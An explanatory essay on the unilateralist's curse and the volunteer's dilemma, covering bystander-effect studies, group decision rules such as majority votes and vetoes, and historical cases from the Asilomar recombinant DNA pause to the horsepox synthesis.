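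The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted this research. Newspapers reported that 38 people watched and did nothing. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, later investigation left it unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to call the police. But they also describe a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. The effect depends on who the other bystanders are. In one later study, women were more willing to intervene against a man attacking a woman when the other bystanders were women, and less willing when they were men.

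Victims are often more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, reanalysed 80 bystander studies and found that a group was more likely than one person to provide help in 60% of them, while one person was more likely to help in the other 40%. The paper also cites security-camera research from several countries, in which people in need were on average more likely to get help when more bystanders were present.

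Diekmann's formula doesn't predict this because it assumes that everyone would act if they were alone. If some people would never act, the willing ones volunteer more often to make up for them, so a group of ten still fails to act 21% of the time unless willing people are very rare. A randomly chosen person who is alone fails to act only if unwilling. So the group does better unless more than 79% of people are willing. In the 80 studies, the turning point was about 80%, although chance errors in measuring how often lone people help would produce part of this pattern anyway. A laboratory experiment in the same paper avoided that problem and found a similar turning point. Campos-Mercade applies the result to whistleblowing and concludes that extra witnesses make a report more likely where few people would risk retaliation, but less likely where most would.

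A second experiment shows people waiting for one another. In *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), a "victim" lost one point every second until a bystander paid four points to stop the loss. Among lone bystanders, 61% chose to pay at once, compared with 18% in pairs and 11% in groups of four. Everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing, so they could not have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Most of the drop came from people choosing to help later rather than refusing to help. Victims still got help more often in larger groups (75% of the time with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four).

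Other laboratory tests give little support to the prediction that larger groups fail more often. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but Campos-Mercade notes that the larger groups were still more likely to produce a volunteer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found no consistent effect of group size on individual decisions.

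The cost of acting has a clearer effect. When Bergstrom and colleagues raised the price of helping a stranger from $1 to $4, the share of people who refused even when nobody else could help rose from 21% to 40%. Depending on the price and on whether volunteers received public credit, 15% to 36% of people wanted to be the one who helped and volunteered at the first possible moment. Their eagerness can get a group out of a volunteer's dilemma, but it would worsen the unilateralist's curse.

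### How the two problems differ

| | Unilateralist's curse | Volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the action | People disagree about whether it does good | People agree that it does good |
| Cost to the person who acts | Little or none | Substantial, though less than the benefit |
| Why others hold back | They think the action is harmful | They hope someone else will act |
| Typical failure | A harmful action goes ahead | Nobody takes a good action, or someone takes it late |
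| Chance of failure as the group grows, in the basic model | Approaches 100% | Approaches c/b |

In both the unilateralist's curse and the volunteer's dilemma, a person's choice is decisive only if nobody else acts. The others' restraint is a reason for caution in the curse, but in the dilemma it doesn't count against the action, and the benefit is lost unless she provides it. Someone who mistakes a volunteer's dilemma for the curse and becomes more reluctant to act will make the delay worse.

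Many real situations contain both problems. Suppose that five employees of an AI company each learn that a model has failed a safety test. The failure is equally likely to be serious or trivial, and each employee's private judgment of which it is has a 75% chance of being right. Telling outsiders does as much good if the failure is serious as it does harm if it is trivial, and whoever speaks may lose her job. This is the earlier example of five people with private signals, with a personal cost added. If k is that cost as a share of the good or harm at stake, and a is the chance that an employee who thinks the failure serious will speak, the equilibrium condition is:

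0.75 · (1 − 0.75a)^4 − 0.25 · (1 − 0.25a)^4 = k

| Personal cost as a share of the stakes | Chance that a worried employee speaks | False alarm over a trivial failure | Silence about a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 10% | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | 17% | 55% |

When people face no penalty for speaking, false alarms are the main danger. A penalty worth a tenth of the stakes makes false alarms and harmful silences about equally common, and at a quarter of the stakes, silence is much the greater danger. If the penalty reaches half the stakes, nobody speaks. Legal protection for those who speak therefore prevents some harmful silences but also allows some more false alarms.

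The two problems do not cancel out here, because the cost deters justified warnings as well as mistaken ones. The average chance of a mistake rises from 29% with no cost to 36% with the highest cost in the table. But these employees already allow for the curse. A moderate cost can improve the decisions of naive actors, who do not, because they will act only if they estimate that the benefit outweighs it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly concede that, in society as a whole, the curse may bring the amount of solo action closer to the best level where other forces strongly discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several such forces, including conformity, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from imprisonment to lost funding and promotion.

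Speaking together can reduce both problems. Employees who compare their judgments are less likely to raise a false alarm, and a company may find it harder to dismiss twenty people than one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a situation in which the burden on each volunteer falls as more people volunteer. If that burden is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to act.

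### When one refusal is enough

In cases of spoiling, where one member's refusal blocks the whole group, the group does too little because its members disagree. For example, a treaty may require every signatory to ratify it before it takes effect, and a committee may be unable to meet if one member stays away.

The mathematics is the same as for the curse, with the sign reversed. If any one of five naive people can block a good proposal, someone will block it as often as at least one of five naive actors would take an action as harmful as the proposal is good, which was 57.8% of the time in the earlier example. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto any resolution that is not procedural. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example,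 the United States said it vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements because the resolution would hinder peace talks.

Someone with a veto, like a juror under a unanimity rule, should assume that everyone else wants to go ahead and take their support as evidence that she is too pessimistic. If seven reviewers have independently approved a proposal, the eighth needs a much stronger objection to block it than she would if she were deciding alone.

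*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the curse to censorship. An author who publishes a post that other members of a forum think dangerous is acting unilaterally. But if any one of a forum's reviewers can block a post, a reviewer who does so against the others' judgment is also acting unilaterally. Davis suspected that people sometimes invoked the curse to justify censorship when their real aim was to protect a group's power. The curse is therefore not by itself a reason for silence, and an objector's judgment needs the same correction as an author's.

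One reply to Davis was that reviewers could vote, so that no single reviewer would have a veto. Another was that some vetoes are easy to get round. If a second forum will publish what the first refuses, the most permissive forum decides what gets published, which is the original curse. Publication is harder to undo than a refusal, which justifies some extra caution about a post that contains a dangerous method, but much less about a discussion of whether a policy is wise. Silencing that kind of discussion also prevents people from learning what others think, which they need to correct their own errors. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* summarised the alternative as thinking independently but acting together.

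### Telling which problem one faces

A person considering acting alone should first find out who else knows and could act. If nobody else could, she faces neither the unilateralist's curse nor the opposite problem of too few people acting, and has to judge the action on its merits. But people often overestimate what others know. Five engineers may each have seen a different part of a failure and assume that somebody else has seen all of it. Their silence doesn't mean that they disagree or have decided to wait, and they may speak up once she tells them what she knows.

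If others do know, she can ask whether they would be glad if somebody else acted. People who are waiting for a volunteer will say yes, while people who think the action is harmful will say no, whoever takes it. A mixture of answers suggests that both problems are present, and the reasons people give for saying no deserve attention before anyone acts. When the action needs everyone's agreement and only one person objects, the danger is spoiling, and the objector should reconsider.

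Sometimes a person can't ask why others haven't acted, because asking would reveal a secret. She then has to infer their reasons from what they stood to gain or lose. Publishing a striking result usually brings credit, so if several capable groups have chosen not to publish one, they probably saw a reason against it. If speaking out would end someone's career, her silence is weak evidence of what she believes. And if everyone agrees that someone should act but each is waiting for another, waiting longer may not help. In the seizure experiment, no student who hadn't reported the emergency within three minutes ever reported it.

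## Which group rules correct the bias, and what does each cost?

Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity applies to anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation". Such a person should reduce their likelihood of taking or blocking the action alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the action would turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, were everyone to follow it, the curse would no longer make the group act too often or too seldom on average.

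The principle is less demanding than its name suggests. It doesn't forbid acting alone or require the group to judge well. A group could satisfy it by letting one randomly chosen member decide, because that person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The principle also assumes that people generally follow it, so it gives little guidance to someone whose colleagues don't.

People can comply by sharing what they know, by correcting their own estimates, or by leaving the decision to the group.

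### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Shared deliberation gives the best results when it works, because the group then uses everyone's evidence. But it takes time, people may not know who else could act, and they may still disagree after a full briefing.

When information is itself dangerous, consultation can spread it. Suppose a scientist has found a way to make a virus more lethal, and publishing it would be harmful (V* = −1). Acting on her own judgment, she publishes 15.9% of the time. If she consults a colleague who had not made the discovery, two people can now publish, and the chance that at least one does rises to 29.2%. If they agree before she shares any details that neither will publish without the other's consent, and both keep the agreement, the chance falls to 2.5%. However, they would then publish a finding worth sharing (V* = +1) only 70.8% of the time, compared with 84.1%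 for the scientist alone.

Someone who can't safely consult anyone can still require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. As the earlier calculations showed, the right threshold depends on how many others could act and how they reason, and she can only guess at both.

Moral deference means following the group's decision while keeping one's own opinion, or, as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist who thinks her colleagues are wrong to oppose publication can keep arguing with them, but she does not publish. Keeping one's own opinion also protects the group's later decisions, because members who adopted the majority's beliefs would bring fewer independent judgments to the next vote.

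The drawback of deference is that a person who defers will sometimes be right and obey anyway. Rule consequentialists, who judge a rule by what happens when people generally accept it, could regard deference as a moral duty. People with other moral views could treat it as a guideline that leads to better results than trusting their own judgment each time.

### Rules for finding the group's decision

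To defer to a group, people need a way to determine what it has decided. Bostrom and colleagues suggest obeying existing laws and customs wherever the bias would disappear if everyone obeyed them. Many people already accept these institutions, so they would need little persuading to follow this rule. But if scientists in every country followed only their own national law, the most permissive country would decide for the world.

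Existing institutions may also handle the risk poorly. Armstrong gives the example of gain-of-function research on flu viruses, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Scientists had developed those checks for ordinary research problems, and Armstrong sees no reason to expect them to cope with a small chance of catastrophe.

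The members of a group who are able to act can instead take a majority vote, accept the result, and encourage others to accept it too. The result follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic member has no more influence than anyone else.

When a group can't vote, each member could follow the rule of acting only if she predicts that a majority would agree. If the predictions were accurate, this would work as well as a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect some benefit even from inaccurate predictions, provided that the most optimistic members realise they are unusually optimistic. That condition is demanding because, in their model, someone who has a positive estimate and no other evidence should expect that most of the others have positive estimates too. She would then act as a naive actor does, so the rule helps only if she has separate evidence of what the others think.

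Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting the tallest person who is able to act decide for everyone. This rule removes the bias without any debate about the action, but it doesn't protect the group from the tallest person's mistakes, and the group is unlikely to accept it. Members would also have to know who else belongs to the group.

### What a veto buys and loses

The table compares rules for five people whose errors in estimating an action's value are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each person supports the action when her estimate is positive. The last column averages over the distribution of true values that Bostrom and colleagues assume, in which good and bad actions are equally common. A group that knew every true value would gain 0.40 on average.

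| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead (V* = −1) | Beneficial action goes ahead (V* = +1) | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| Any two may act together | 18.1% | 99.7% | 0.32 |
| One designated person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
| Majority (three of five) | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.35 |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.32 |
| Unanimity (each holds a veto) | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |
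| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 |

A majority vote blocks more harmful actions and allows more beneficial ones than a single decision-maker does, and it performs nearly as well as pooling the group's estimates. Requiring one supporter besides the person who wants to act prevents more than two-thirds of the harmful actions and almost none of the beneficial ones.

Giving everyone a veto almost eliminates harmful actions, but the group passes up more than half of the beneficial ones. On average, the group gains no more than it would if anyone could act alone. The loss grows with group size. With ten veto-holders, the beneficial action goes ahead 17.8% of the time, and with twenty, only 3.2%.

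A veto may still be worth having when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. With the error rates in the table, and good and bad actions equally common, requiring four out of five people to agree is better than requiring a simple majority if a harmful action does more than about five times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. Requiring all five to agree, which gives each person a veto, is better still only if the damage is at least about 150 times as large as the benefit. That ratio is plausible for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but not for most research.

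These benefits depend on people judging independently. If half the variance in the five people's errors came from a shared source, a majority would approve the harmful action about 11% of the time instead of 3.1%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives an example in which 90% of a population takes its opinion from the same guru. Agreement among the other 10%, who follow many different gurus, might be better evidence than the majority's view.

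### Who should have a vote?

The obvious voters are the people able to take the action, who are often easy to identify. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that if two of the three people able to act are in favour, the action goes ahead even if it affects millions of others and almost all of them oppose it. The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge the action, or everyone it would affect.

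A vote among those able to act also leaves out people who could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the action was a bad idea. The vote can then fail to correct any of the bias. Suppose ten laboratories consider a harmful technology with V* = −1, and only those with a favourable first estimate build it. If they learn nothing new while building it, a vote among the builders will always approve its use. The technology is then used 82.2% of the time, the same as without a vote.

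Widening the vote to include outsiders is difficult because they may know too little to judge. When the question is whether to reveal a secret, nobody can inform them without revealing it. The insiders can ask how outsiders would vote if they knew the facts, but they must answer that question themselves.

A group may also include a member who refuses to be bound by its vote. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others when it won't make the same sacrifice, and excluding it might encourage nations to agree to be bound by such votes.

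In the five-person model, counting the vote of a fifth nation outside the agreement makes no difference if the other four always need three votes in favour. If the fifth nation supports the project, the project goes ahead anyway, and if it opposes the project, the other four still need three votes among themselves. Either way, the harmful project happens 17% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all five were bound and 57.8% if none were. An agreement can therefore be worth making even if one party stays outside it, at least when that party's judgment is no worse than the others'.

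### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists adopted a group rule of this kind for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg first held back alone, postponing further work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. He had combined DNA from a tumour virus with bacterial genes, and a colleague had warned that such material might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

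Berg's restraint did not stop anyone else. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were soon asking for materials to do the type of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier. Berg was shocked, and in April 1974 he and a small committee decided to ask all researchers to pause together.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The eleven signatories also asked for an international meeting early the next year and acknowledged that they were acting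 on potential rather than demonstrated dangers.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists as well as lawyers and journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, the precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Some experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

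The decision was not unanimous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought everyone should get on with their experiments. If every participant had held a veto, he could have blocked the agreement.

Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) and the National Library of Medicine both report that all scientists observed the pause, despite many protests. Neither describes any inspections, so this is mainly evidence about work that other scientists could see. According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

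The later rules were easier to enforce because the US National Institutes of Health, which issued them as guidelines in July 1976, funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. Berg writes that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. In hindsight, the pause delayed useful work and probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known that in 1974. Berg credits the scientists' openness with winning public trust and avoiding restrictive national legislation.

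Critics have focused on who took part. Most of the voters wanted to do the research themselves, and Capron, a participant, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they were mostly excited about doing it. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference strengthened the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules and that physical risks matter most. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises her argument that the scientists therefore failed to foresee later disputes in poorer countries over patents and genetically modified crops. Cobb writes that shortly before the meeting Berg was horrified to learn that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had come out at the time, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation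 as a way of getting rich.

Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later controversies such as embryonic stem cell research, where commercial interests and moral disagreements are much stronger. A 2025 meeting at Asilomar partly supports his view. Cobb reports that about 300 people discussed a wide range of biotechnology issues there and published 27 statements, each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. Statements with so little required support can show what some participants think, but they can't settle what the group will do.

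### The journal editors' agreement

In 2003 a group of scientific journals tried to control publication rather than research. Two recent studies had caused alarm, one by producing a mousepox virus that could overcome genetic resistance to the disease and the other by making poliovirus from chemicals. After a meeting in January, 32 editors, scientists and officials signed the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included Eckard Wimmer, who had helped make the poliovirus. They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit, the author should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

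The signatories said they could not yet list or define the information that was too dangerous to publish. The microbiologist Falkow criticised that gap in *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003). Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some saw the agreement as an attempt to avoid heavy-handed government regulation.

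Bostrom and colleagues think the agreement may have helped lift the curse. But each editor still decides separately, so the problem can reappear among the journals. If an author submits a harmful paper to five journals in turn, and each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly accepting it, the chance that one publishes it is again 57.8%. To prevent this, the journals would need to share their rejections or refer difficult papers to a common panel. Even then, as the signatories recognised, scientists can present their results at meetings or post them online.

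The pause on recombinant DNA was easier to keep than the journals' agreement because it named particular experiments, set a date for reconsidering them, and soon had a major funder's support. The journals' agreement had none of these features, and it did not prevent one team from later synthesising the horsepox virus and publishing its genome. Lewis and colleagues cite this as an example of a single group imposing its decision on everyone.

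## Has acting alone done more good or harm in the past?

Bostrom and colleagues raise this question as an objection to their own proposal. They concede that it is not at all clear that following the principle of conformity in the past would have made the world better. People who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what is now widely regarded as progress. In their 2013 paper, they give the example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. They called this implication embarrassing, and the 2016 version leaves Galileo out.

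David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment still hold people back, and that the greatest obstacle is the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. In most fields, he thinks, the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. He accepts that weapons technology needs special caution, but he thinks people in that field already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals add little to the risk. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should explain what specific harm it would do.

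His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. These two are weak evidence about the curse, because Nazi officials and slaveholders did not share Schindler's or Tubman's aims. Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, is a better example, since his critics also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing, count the deaths and stop if it did no good.

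Acting alone may often turn out well because of institutions that, Armstrong argues, keep the curse in check. Some of them, such as courts, politics, markets and universities, put individual bias to good use by setting people with one-sided views against each other. But governments in the 1920s had no efficient way to detect or regulate pollution, so nothing corrected the mistake when a designer put lead in petrol. Armstrong adds that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on models and their estimates differ more widely, which makes the curse worse. If he is right, a good record in fields with working safeguards is a poor guide to fields without them.

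### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues regard the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one of the clearer cases of harm. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported rabbits from England to hunt on his estate in Victoria. Within about fifty years the rabbits had spread across the continent, and they still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

Genetic evidence supports the story that Austin was responsible. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed DNA from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group, which the study traced to the part of south-west England where Austin's family had caught his rabbits.

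Any landowner could import rabbits, and nobody could recall them once they had spread. But other people were not holding back. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 importations before Austin's, at least 30% of which ended in releases into the wild. McLennan (2015) notes in *Australia's Rabbits* that another landowner, Thomas Holt, also imported them for sport. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's *If it Lives, We Want It* (2018) describes the Acclimatisation Society of Victoria, founded in 1861 to bring in foreign species. The colony's most eminent scientists ran it and thought Australia's native plants and animals greatly inferior to Europe's.

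A vote among landowners would probably have approved Austin's plan, because nearly everyone shared his mistake. The principle of conformity can't correct a shared mistake. Austin also wanted something to shoot, while the model assumes that people act out of concern for the common good.

The number of possible actors still mattered, but for a different reason. Each new importer made it more likely that someone would bring in rabbits that could thrive in the country. Most of the earlier rabbits were domestic, while some of Austin's were wild and probably better suited to it.

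The earlier releases could also have given false reassurance, because there had been at least 27 and none had started an invasion. If each release had a 3% chance of starting one, there would still have been a 44% chance that none of the 27 did.

### Nuclear secrets

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep the relevant results from Nazi Germany. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss them only in private.

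*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. In March, after experiments at Columbia showed that fission does release neutrons, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disagreed but, in an example of moral deference, said he would abide by the wish of the majority of the three.

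Extending the agreement to other laboratories was harder. Joliot's team had heard nothing more from Szilard for weeks, assumed he had dropped the idea, and published its own finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's friends then proposed that physicists submit their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but delay publication. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

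Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found other reasons. The French team believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. The agreement collapsed, and both the French and the Columbia groups published their estimates of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases.

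The structure of this case fits the model well, because any one laboratory could make the others' silence useless by publishing. But the French were also competing for credit and money, which fits the model less well. They also had little reason to trust the agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind it, and Fermi had written to Joliot about his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. Weart suggests they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

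Physicists did establish fairly complete secrecy more than a year later. By then the Columbia group had found that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and kept the result secret. German physicists gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, after a misleading measurement of their own. The later secrecy may therefore have done some good, although Germany's failure to build a bomb had other causes.

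In 1979, the American magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, its staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, and that ending this mattered more than the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon.

The Progressive dates the first court order against publishing Morland's H-bomb article to 9 March. Later that month the judge made a last-minute plea for voluntary restraint, and when it failed he extended the ban with a preliminary injunction, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. On 16 September, after the government had restrained The Progressive for six months, a small newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, made the effort pointless by printing a letter containing similar information. The Justice Department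 dropped its case a day later, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article appeared that November.

Other features of the case fit the model poorly. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to know the mechanism (five had tested hydrogen bombs by then) and that each had chosen not to reveal it. But governments keep weapons secret for military advantage, so their silence is weak evidence that publication would harm the world.

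It is also unclear how much of a secret remained. Morland insisted that he had used public information, but officials suspected that scientists at government laboratories had helped him (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). Independent experts argued that the article contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. If they were right, publishing the article did little harm, so suppressing it would have done little good. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was perhaps too soon to say whether publication had been a mistake.

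### Ellsberg and Petrov

In 1971 the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues write that the papers revealed how hopeless the American military position was. They presume that most people with access to the documents thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would apparently have stayed silent.

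One possible reply is that Ellsberg's peers were poor judges. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that most of those who kept quiet had been involved in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers exposed. Leaking was also dangerous, so some of his colleagues may have agreed with him but been afraid to act. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes carrying up to 115 years in prison in total, although a judge later dismissed the case. He also could not publish the papers alone, because editors had to agree that the public should see them.

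In another reply, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. The American public, or opponents of the war around the world, might have supported the leak. This makes the principle more attractive but easier to abuse, since someone who can choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with her. To avoid this, she would need to decide who should vote before estimating the result.

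The 2013 paper also considers groups whose cooperation is harmful. If several mafia bosses form a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving, society benefits if each is willing to leave without consulting the others. The principle of conformity applies only to people acting for the common good, so it doesn't require the bosses to stay. But a norm of deferring to colleagues could still protect officials who are hiding their own failures.

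Stanislav Petrov, another of Hornbein's examples, was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov's decision was courageous, but it is a poor test of the unilateralist's curse. No colleagues had considered taking the same step and decided against it. Assessing the warning was his job, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The situation was closer to spoiling, because a launch needed several people's cooperation and one of them could block it. Spoiling creates a bias towards too few launches, which few people would want to correct. An error by Petrov would also have been easier to correct than a mistaken nuclear strike, because radar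 would have detected real missiles minutes later, whereas nobody could have recalled a strike.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta described building the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared that the same method could help someone recreate smallpox itself. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* page recommends a February 2018 article by Gregory Lewis on whether this was a case of the curse.

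Of the six cases, this one is closest to the vaccine story that Bostrom and colleagues use to introduce the unilateralist's curse. Several laboratories could do the work, any of them could publish the method, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. Both the researchers and their critics said they wanted to protect public health, but a company that hoped to sell the vaccine had funded the work, so the motives were mixed.

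The main uncertainty is how many other teams considered the project and rejected it as too dangerous. If many did, Evans's team was probably the most optimistic of a large group. But most virologists may simply have had no use for horsepox, in which case their inaction is no evidence against the work. The added danger depends on how much scientists learned from the paper that they didn't already know from the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Nobody is known to have made smallpox this way since, but a published method remains available indefinitely, and the tools for using it keep getting cheaper.

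### Is the historical record misleading?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that unilateralism may seem to have done mostly good only because people remember its successes better than its failures. Suppose 40 of 100 solo actions did good and 60 did harm. If people remember half of the good ones and a tenth of the harmful ones, they will recall 20 successes and 6 failures.

The bias could also run the other way, with harmful cases remembered more than helpful ones. The release of rabbits in Australia is famous, but nobody keeps a list of programmers who released useful free software without asking anyone. Bostrom and colleagues add that successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme, which would explain why people remember them but also make each one count for more. For example, ten successes that each do 20 units of good outweigh 90 failures that each do one unit of harm.

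Their other main reply, mentioned earlier, is to concede that the curse may have helped by offsetting too much deference to authority. Freitas-Groff concludes in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) that if people already instinctively conform about the right amount, deliberately conforming more would be a mistake.

The model from the earlier sections shows how much harm that mistake could do. With four actors, the best shared threshold was an estimate of 1, which gave an average gain of 0.33 units per decision. If fear of punishment already holds the actors to that threshold, and they then read about the curse and raise it to 2, their average gain falls to 0.23, no better than that of naive actors. They would also pass up a good action with V* = +1 about half the time, compared with 6.3% with a threshold of 1.

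The 2013 paper offers luck as a further explanation. A gambler can win a single bad bet, but probably won't come out ahead after hundreds of independent ones. The outcomes of past solo actions may not have been independent, though. People who defied authority were often betting on science and innovation, so humanity may in effect have made one very large bet and won.

These explanations lead to different advice. If past unilateralists were lucky, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should adopt it only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, where prizes now go to those who are original and first. They add that correcting one bias but not the other could make matters worse.

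Some of Hornbein's commenters thought that new technology had made the past a poor guide. One wrote that acting alone is good until it suddenly isn't, and another replied that every age could have said the same. The first answered that earlier inventors mostly affected the timing of inventions, because someone else would have made the same ones slightly later, whereas a future invention might decide whether humanity survives. If so, a long record of benefits would not be enough to justify a general policy of acting alone.

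The six cases show that acting alone can do great harm and great good, but they can't settle which it has done more of overall. People discuss these cases because they are famous, and nobody has counted the actions that drew no attention.

Successful restraint is even harder to count. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and decided to tell nobody. He kept quiet until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. If he had stayed silent for good, his decision would probably have left no trace. A fair test would need a list of situations made before anyone knew the results, such as every paper that journals reviewed for possible misuse. Researchers would then have to follow both the papers that were published and those that weren't. Neither Hornbein nor Bostrom and colleagues have such evidence,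 so the historical record doesn't show whether acting alone is mostly good or mostly bad.

### What separates the better cases from the worse ones

The cases are more useful for deciding which facts to look for. One is whether the action can be reversed. Handwashing on a hospital ward could be stopped if it went badly, so it was a much safer experiment than releasing wild rabbits. But reversibility can't be the only test, because Ellsberg's leak was as irreversible as the horsepox paper.

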